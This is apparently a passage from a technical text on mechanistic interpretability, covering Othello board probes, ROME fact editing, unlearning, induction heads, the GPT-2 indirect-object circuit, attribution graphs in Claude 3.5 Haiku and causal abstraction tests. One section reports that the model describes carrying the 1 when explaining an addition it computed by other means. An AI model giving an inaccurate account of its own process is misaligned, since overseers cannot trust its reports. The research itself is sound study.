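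Li and colleagues did the equivalent with the network by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, such as a white disc on E6 turned black, and then letting the network finish its computation. They had to repeat the adjustment at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers build up the board while others already read from it, so a change at one layer has some effect but later layers partly undo it.

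Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to make the change. At every layer, they added a multiple of a single direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α·d

where x is the residual stream, d is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square, and α sets the strength. They then counted errors against the altered board. If that board allows ten legal moves, they took the network's ten top predictions and counted each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions of the unedited network gave 2.72 errors on average. After the researchers had changed a disc's owner, the average was 0.10, and after they had erased a disc it was 0.02.

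This is strong evidence for all three claims. The probe reads the board from the network's activations, the network's moves change to match when that internal board is edited, and the edit causes a predictable mistake, because the network plays moves that are legal on the edited board rather than the one in the game. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

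The result has also held up in other versions of the game. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained each network on games played under two sets of rules and fitted a separate probe for each game. Directions from one game's probe altered the network's representation of the board in the other game nearly as well as that game's own directions, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. So the similarity of two directions is an imperfect guide to whether a network uses them the same way.

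### Where a fact seems to be

The Othello network computes the board state from its input, but a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" has to get the answer from its weights. Researchers have therefore asked which weights store that fact.

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and others gave an influential answer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a GPT model on a factual statement about the Eiffel Tower, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer gave the correct answer. In the noisy run, they restored one activation at a time from the first run and checked whether the answer returned. Among the MLP layers, restoring those in the middle of the network at the subject's last token had the largest effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers work like a lookup table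 that takes in a subject and returns facts about it.

They tested the idea by rewriting an entry, with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). Inside the chosen MLP layer, the subject produces a pattern of neuron activations k, and a matrix W turns this pattern into the layer's output, Wk. Suppose v is an output that would lead the model to answer "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

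The term kᵀk is the sum of the squared entries of k, and for another pattern j, kᵀj is the sum of the products of matching entries. With the new matrix, the pattern for the Eiffel Tower gives exactly v. The output for any other pattern j shifts in proportion to kᵀj, so it stays the same when kᵀj is zero. If k is (1, 0) and the Louvre's pattern is (0.1, 1), the Louvre's output shifts by a tenth as much as the Eiffel Tower's. To limit such side effects, the actual method also takes into account which patterns the layer usually receives. After the edit, the model often answered differently worded prompts as though the tower stood in Rome, and it kept most of its facts about other subjects.

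In 2023 Peter Hase and others compared, for each fact, how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit to that layer worked, and found the two almost unrelated. Earlier, a successful edit at a layer that tracing pointed to had seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, edits should work best in the layers that tracing points to most strongly. The researchers also tried several variations, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. In one of them tracing did help to predict success, but knowing which layer the edit changed was a far better predictor.

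A successful edit is weak evidence about where the original fact was stored, because a transformer adds together the contributions of its layers. Suppose several layers together put the logit for "Paris" 5 above the logit for "Rome". An edit to some other layer that adds 7 to the logit for "Rome" puts it 2 ahead, so the model now favours "Rome" even though the original layers still supply "Paris". Causal tracing may still be right about which activations carry the answer on a given prompt, because a layer can pass on information that other layers retrieved.

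### Facts without a single location

Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons for related concepts. A fact about the Eiffel Tower, for example, might be spread over neurons for France, monuments and Paris. This fits poorly with the lookup table, which suggests that each fact has one entry. A language model recalls a fact by several paths, so changing only a few neurons usually doesn't make the model get it wrong.

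Such neurons are used for more than one fact. The "John" neuron, for example, is used for two unrelated facts, so deleting it to remove one could also damage the other. A model can therefore contain a fact even when no part of the model contains only that fact.

The labels on these neurons depend on the Jacobian lens, which averages measurements over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions corrupts the average. Their improved version, which they describe as early work, more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Some of the original labels may change as the tools improve.

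### Hiding knowledge and removing it

Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge, such as hazardous technical information, from a trained model without harming its other abilities. Their designers usually judge success by whether the model's score on a test of the unwanted subject drops to the level of guessing while its scores on other subjects stay the same.

Shone and Dunlap concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that they examined 23 publicly available models that had been made to unlearn material about cyberattacks. The models seemed to have forgotten the material on the standard test, but by a second measure, 14 of them still favoured the correct answer on most of the questions that the original model had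 answered correctly.

For those 14 models, the low score showed that the network no longer used the information when it answered the test, but could not show that the information was gone. The study didn't examine whether any of the models could give someone practical help with an attack, and it didn't cover Anthropic's commercial models.

Removing a capability is hard partly because it may not be a separate piece of the network. A forum post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, argues that what people see as a single capability results from the structure the network learned, and that removing it would mean changing that structure throughout. The evidence about facts fits this view, since the neurons that support one fact also support others. Some researchers are more hopeful about precise edits. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025)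 splits up a model's weights to find the pieces that encode a concept such as Harry Potter, edits those pieces and puts the weights back together. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping dangerous information separate from the start of training.

### What a network knows and how it uses it

A complete list of what the Othello network represents would include the state of every square and which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for flipped discs. When they subtracted that direction for one flipped disc, the errors measured against the correspondingly altered board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

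The list would not show how the network arrives at any of this. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the process. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used, and that is enough to tell which squares are empty. A probe for whether a square was empty was right 77% of the time before those heads and 99% after. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

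The list also would not show what the network does with the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the standard account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by comparing the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest at which all the predicted moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the network often got all the moves right at an earlier layer than all the squares, and this became more common towards the end.

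Late in a game of Othello, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them, such as checking what surrounds an empty square. But altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed the moves it predicted in these positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network uses that representation there too. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it has several circuits for the same task. Someone who knows only that the network represents the board can't tell which circuit produced a particular move.

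## How the parts work together: circuits

A label for each part of a network leaves out how the parts affect one another. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out one task.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

The smallest well-understood circuit consists of two attention heads. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the heads raise the probability that "B" comes next.

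Every attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current token and a key from the stream at each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the larger that token's share of the attention. The information the head then takes from a token is called the value.

Suppose the text so far is "Aunt Sally smiled and Aunt". A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, always attends to the token just before the current one and copies its identity forward:

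| Token | The embedding writes | The previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| Aunt | "Aunt" | nothing |
| Sally | "Sally" | "comes after Aunt" |
| smiled | "smiled" | "comes after Sally" |
| and | "and" | "comes after smiled" |
| Aunt | "Aunt" | "comes after and" |

A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses these notes as keys. At the last token, its query amounts to "comes after Aunt", and only the key at "Sally" matches. Each token's share of the attention is proportional to e raised to its match score, so if "Sally" scores 5 and the other four tokens score 0, "Sally" gets 148 / (148 + 4), or 97%, of the attention. The head copies "Sally" into the stream at the last token, which raises the logit for "Sally".

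Neither head can do this alone. Without the previous-token head, the stream at "Sally" contains no information about "Aunt", so the induction head has nothing to match. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reduces the task to a minimal benchmark, on which single-layer models failed. In a two-layer model, no head showed either behaviour at training step 120. By step 200, the loss had dropped, the first layer's heads attended to the previous token, and the second layer's heads had become induction heads.

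The circuit applies a rule, so "Aunt Sally" doesn't need to have appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore identifies induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with random tokens, so a head that attends to the token that came next the first time and raises its logit must be relying on the repetition.

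Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 transformers and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improved abruptly in the same period. In small models without MLP layers, the ablations and the weights both support the proposal. In large models the evidence is mainly a correlation, so something else that changed in the same period could also explain the improvement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the mechanism behind this behaviour becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs.

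### Mary and John

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied how it completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A person could find it by listing the names so far, dropping any that appears twice and giving the one that remains.

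Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time. The logit for the right name was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model got 79.7% of prompts right on this task, so the success rate evidently depends on which prompts are used and how they are scored.

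Wang and colleagues found 26 heads involved in the task and sorted them into seven classes:

| Class of head | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "went" comes after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Write the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Also signal the position of the first "John" |
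| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here John. The heads affect one another through keys, values and queries. The previous-token heads change the keys of the induction heads, as in the two-head circuit. The induction and duplicate-token heads supply the values of the S-inhibition heads. The S-inhibition heads then change the queries of the name movers, so that "Mary" matches better than "John".

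In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared, though Wang and colleagues didn't work out how. By the rule above, the induction heads should instead predict "went", the word that followed "John" the first time. Someone who had labelled the induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text would have labelled them correctly but misunderstood their role here.

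### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output everywhere. If a head in layer 7 affects the answer both directly and through a head in layer 9, patching it measures both effects together. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate them. It changes a head's output only along routes that reach one chosen destination without passing through other attention heads. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, so there was no repeated name to detect.

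They began at the end of the network and worked backwards.

1. They patched each head's direct route to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 turned out to raise the right name's lead substantially, and two in layers 10 and 11 lowered it. The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average attention share of 0.59. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the stream at various names by the heads' weights. The name itself came out among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.
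2. They patched the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 mattered, and patching them made the name movers attend more to "John". These are the S-inhibition heads. They pass on two signals, which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect.
3. They patched the routes to the S-inhibition heads' values and found four more heads, all active at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John" and two to the word after it. Patching in outputs from sentences where the position signal was different removed nearly as much of the right name's lead as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves (at least 88%). Patching in outputs for a different name at the same position removed less than 8% as much.

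The last result is what one would expect if these heads communicate where a name was and not which name it was.

The account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small could not do the task when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLP layers after the first, so those layers do something the circuit doesn't explain. An early look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, also found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the answer, but some of them attended to neither name. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that circuits in larger language models are denser and harder to isolate.

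### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by three criteria, all of which use F, the average amount by which the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's. C is the circuit and M is the whole model. To run C alone, they set every other attention head to its average activation on the three-name sentences.

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit C to do the task about as well as the whole model M. The model's F is 3.56 and the circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

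**Completeness** requires C to contain everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful but would leave out half the mechanism. To detect this, the researchers removed the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model and calculated

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small for every choice of K. If K is the only route in the circuit but the model has others, removing K makes the circuit fail while the model still works, and the difference is large. There are too many possible sets to test them all. Randomly chosen sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but when the researchers built sets one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes,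 and nobody had an interpretation for them.

**Minimality** requires every head in C to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head important. With those other heads removed, removing the head itself always changed F by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers was more faithful than the full circuit, with an F only 0.1 away from the model's. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. Judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse account, and several different circuits might pass that test.

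The researchers also used the circuit to predict an error. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. They inserted a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes the altered sentences.

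### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output, the right name's lead over the other name fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads that now did the copying. They called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like weak name movers, two attend equally to both names, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

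Backup heads make ablation hard to interpret. Suppose the name movers contribute 3 to the lead, and removing them causes backup heads to contribute an extra 2.8. Ablating the name movers would then reduce the lead by only 0.2, although they supplied nearly all of it in the intact model. Ablating a backup head in an intact model also changes little, which suggests that it has no role, but backup heads are why the model survives the loss of the name movers. A claim about a part's role therefore has to specify whether the other parts can adjust. Path patching to the logits measures a head's direct contribution before later heads can react, while ablation measures the outcome after they have reacted.

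Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Compensation also occurs among induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces such heads to the training examples that promote them, found that some induction heads became much weaker while others became stronger in a model with 160 million weights. In a model with 14 million weights, the heads mostly changed in the same direction.

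### Attribution graphs

An attention head is a large unit that may do many unrelated things on other texts, and Wang and colleagues needed a separate investigation for each step. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a more automatic method that uses features as the parts. It starts with a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

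The replacement model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had chosen prompts that the original got right without being very confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, and fix the attention shares at the values the original model computes. With the errors added, every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

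The strength of a connection between two features is the activation of the sending feature times a weight, and the input to the receiving feature is the sum of these strengths. For example, if a "Texas" feature with activation 2 has a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "capital" feature with activation 1 has a weight of 0.5 to it, they contribute 1.2 and 0.5. An error term might add 0.1, for a total of 1.8. The network of all such connections is called an attribution graph.

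Even a short prompt can involve millions of connections between features. A pruning program keeps the features that most influence the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour they explain by 20%. Researchers then read the remaining features, label them and group similar ones by hand.

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test it in the original model by suppressing a group of features and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

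### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the intermediate step, and these combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

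The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted the features for California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain this result. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

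### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers also used attribution graphs to find the two paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and record when each feature is active, so they could describe the features on these paths exactly.

On the path for size, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the path for the last digit, a feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

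The 6-and-9 feature works like an entry in a memorised table. The model needs this step because a single feature can't detect all the pairs that sum to 5, for example, without also being active for other sums. Before the threshold is applied, a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together use the same four contributions as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the two pairs of inputs have the same total. If the first two inputs are above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, and the feature will also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

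Interventions mostly supported the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place and kept the tens digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

When asked how it got 95, the model describes carrying the 1 rather than the method it used. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. A July 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the addition features belong to the automatic part, that would help explain why the model's description omits them.

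The 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and both papers explain why the method fails on other prompts.

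The error terms are one reason. They affect later features but have no inputs, so a trail that reaches one ends there. When the words of a request for malicious software were deliberately garbled, almost every important item at the garbled tokens was an error term, and the researchers could not find out why the model refused.

The graphs also leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the model answers a question, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are off, which the graph doesn't show. The researchers worked around this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

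Another weakness is that the transcoder may compute its output in different steps from the original model. On a prompt about capitals, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, while the cross-layer version put them all in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" gradually, the graph misrepresents that process. In tests of individual features, the influence predicted by the graph agreed fairly well with the effect of ablation (a rank correlation of 0.72). Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers. The researchers also usually tested whole groups of features and reported the range of layers where the intervention worked best, so the successful tests confirm only the graphs' broad structure.

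The method's most serious gap is that it can't explain the attention shares, because it holds them fixed. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows only that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Analyzing the two-head circuit would have explained more.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this a few months later. A head's score for a token comes from multiplying the stream at the current token, the stream at the earlier token and a fixed matrix W. If each stream is a sum of features, with strengths aᵢ and bⱼ and directions uᵢ and vⱼ, then apart from some error and constant terms the score is

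sum over all pairs i, j of aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Researchers can then rank the pairs of features by how much attention each pair attracts. On the Aunt Sally text, a pair for "name of an aunt or uncle" was among the strongest. When the researchers removed that feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The two-head circuit has a recognisable counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some heads mark "Sally" as coming after "Aunt", and later heads find it and copy it. But the search also relies on the meaning of the words, and the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop it. They think so many were needed because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers do. When they prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

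In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published replications and extensions of the work on attribution graphs.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues traced circuits between a model's own neurons without using a transcoder, so nothing replaces the MLP layers and there are no error terms. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete".

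They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each type of example, kept those with the highest attribution scores, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. With about 200, the model kept nearly all of the behaviour when every other neuron was set to its average, and lost nearly all of it when only the chosen neurons were set to theirs. The second test is a weaker form of Wang and colleagues' completeness, because it removes the whole circuit at once and doesn't test subsets of it.

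Arora and colleagues improved on earlier neuron circuits largely by using each neuron's own activation. The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLP layer's output to the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoder features, but Arora and colleagues object that this comparison included only neurons above a certain activation and never ran the same tracing method on all neurons.

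A set of neurons is still not a full circuit, because it doesn't specify the connections. The connections far outnumber the neurons, and the best method needed about 100,000 of them to recover just over 80% of the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in an instruction-following version of the model. The tracing found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, although the parts and the model were different. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the answer in the expected direction. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The agreement between the two studies is good evidence for the intermediate step, though Arora and colleagues chose their 23 neurons knowing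 which groups to expect. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From one prompt to the whole network

An attribution graph describes what happened on one prompt. To describe how a network is organised, we need connections that hold for many prompts. In a replacement model, we can calculate how closely the direction one feature writes matches the direction a later feature reads. The result, the virtual weight V, is the same for every prompt.

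Most virtual weights are hard to interpret because millions of features share the residual stream, and some pairs match by accident. Two features may have a large V and never be active on the same text, so the connection never has any effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how often the features occur together:

V × average(aₛ · aₜ) / average(aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the sending and the receiving feature. For a pair that is never active together, the result is zero. They had most success with addition, where they kept only features that are active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections then made sense. For example, features for answers that end in 5 receive input from "6 and 9" and "7 and 8" features.

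Such general connections also help to label single features. In the same collection of notes as Ayonrinde and Lindsey's, Purvi Goel and others describe two features that seem to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer for the colour of grass to red, while suppressing the other did nothing. The weighted connections explain the difference, since the feature with no effect leads mainly to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. Suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green. The researchers then gave a language model ten groups of similar-looking features and had it pick the feature in each group that would affect a given answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the texts that activate the features most, and a modestly better 0.381 when it was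 also given their connections.

Lindsey and colleagues instead looked for patterns that recur across the graphs of many prompts. For almost every prompt, the model reached the answer by several parallel routes, as with Dallas. Late layers often contained features that lower the probability of the token the model is about to produce. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small do the same, and Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model less confident and so limit its loss when it is wrong. These patterns begin to form a general description, but they come from prompts on which the method worked.

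Weighting connections by joint activity can also miss inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula gives their connection a value of zero. A map of Claude 3.5 Haiku made this way would therefore tend to omit the connections through which a familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" feature, even though they help determine whether the model answers a question.

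## Testing a mechanistic account, and whether only one account can pass

Removing a part of a network shows whether the network needs that part, but not what the part computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it adds a and b first, then c. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that adds b and c first would give the same answers. The researcher needs an experiment in which the two procedures would produce different results.

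### Swapping an intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe such an experiment. The researcher writes the proposed algorithm as steps, here s = a + b and then s + c, and picks a place in the network that might hold s, such as a group of neurons. The test takes three runs:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and save the activations at that place. If the account is right, they stand for 9.
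2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
3. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, with the saved activations inserted.

Changing s to 9 in the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should now output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use these activations, and an output of 15 would suggest that they hold the sum of all three numbers. Geiger and colleagues call the swap an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but the algorithm gives an exact prediction, whereas most patching experiments only measure how much the output changes.

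One swap can mislead, because the output would also be 12 if the place held b + c. The inserted value would be 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would add 1. With activations saved from (4, 5, 9) instead, the output should still be 12 if the place holds a + b, but 15 if it holds b + c. Geiger and colleagues therefore require a match for every pair of inputs. If the numbers run from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. The place that holds c must pass the same test.

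If every swap matches, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. It relies on an alignment, which assigns a set of network parts to each value in the algorithm, along with a rule τ for translating their activations into that value. For every input x, and every change i to the activations that the alignment can translate, the following must hold:

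τ(network run on x with change i) = algorithm run on τ(x) with change τ(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. An alignment can leave out some of the network's parts, merge several parts into one value, and treat different activations as the same value, which is how an algorithm with two steps can describe a network with thousands of neurons.

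An exact match is all or nothing, which makes partly correct explanations hard to compare, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out. Researchers usually report a score instead:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer / swaps tried

If 940 of 1,000 swaps match the account's prediction, the score is 94%, but the score depends on which swaps the researcher tries. Inserting the activations from (2, 1, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should change nothing, since the first two numbers add up to 3 in both, so even a place with no effect on the network's output would pass. Guessing also scores 50% when the answer is yes or no and both are equally common.

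In the two-neuron distance network, the test rejects a wrong account that a probe would support. According to this account, the network doubles the positive part of a − b and then subtracts a − b. The positive part always equals neuron A's activation, so a probe would find it there perfectly. If we insert A's activation for the inputs 3 and 7 into a run on 5 and 3, the positive part becomes 0, and under this account the output should be 0 − 2 = −2. The network outputs 0, so the account fails.

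Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the method on two networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combine words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a known algorithm finds the answer by comparing matching phrases and combining the results. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of difficult new examples right and partly matched this algorithm in the swaps. An older type of network got only 46% right and didn't match the algorithm.

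### Alignments found by training

The test needs a place to look, and the value may not sit in any particular group of neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example with two neurons. The network takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and decides whether both are true. Its neurons hold the two inputs after a rotation by 20°:

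| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Suppose a researcher thinks neuron 1 holds the first input, and so copies that neuron's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1). The first input should now count as true, so the network should answer "true". But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so it answers "false". If the researcher instead rotates the two activations back by 20°, swaps the first number and rotates them forward again, the network answers "true". The network does carry out the algorithm, but the first test failed because the researcher looked for the values in single neurons.

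Distributed alignment search finds such rotations by keeping the network's weights fixed and training only the rotation, so that swaps in the rotated activations give the answers that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested it on a three-layer network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks each pair and then compares the two results. With 16 neurons per layer, the method found an alignment for this algorithm in the first layer with a score of 100%. The best alignment with groups of neurons scored 73%.

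They also tried an algorithm that keeps the first object itself and does everything else in the last step. This algorithm gives the same correct answers, but it scored only about 50%, which is chance. The test can therefore reject an account that predicts every output correctly.

An alignment can score perfectly and still misdescribe what a network stores. In another experiment, an alignment scored 100% for the hypothesis that a version of BERT stored, as one value, whether a word in one sentence implies the matching word in another, as "taxi" implies "car". But Geiger, Wu and colleagues then split the activations almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network was storing the two words side by side and had not yet computed how they were related, so researchers who stopped at the first score would have placed that step too early.

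*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also applied the method to a much larger model, the 7-billion-weight language model Alpaca, and found alignments with an algorithm that has two yes-or-no intermediate values.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a value and checks that the answer changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes every replacement that should not matter if the account is right, and measures how much worse the network performs.

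Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C plays no part. Under this account, one can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements at once as the account allows, drawing new random inputs as it goes.

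The replacements are always activations that the network computes on some input. Redwood Research prefers these to zeros or averages, which can put the network in a state it never normally reaches. The test gives a single score for the whole account, where 100% means that the network performs as well as it did before the replacements.

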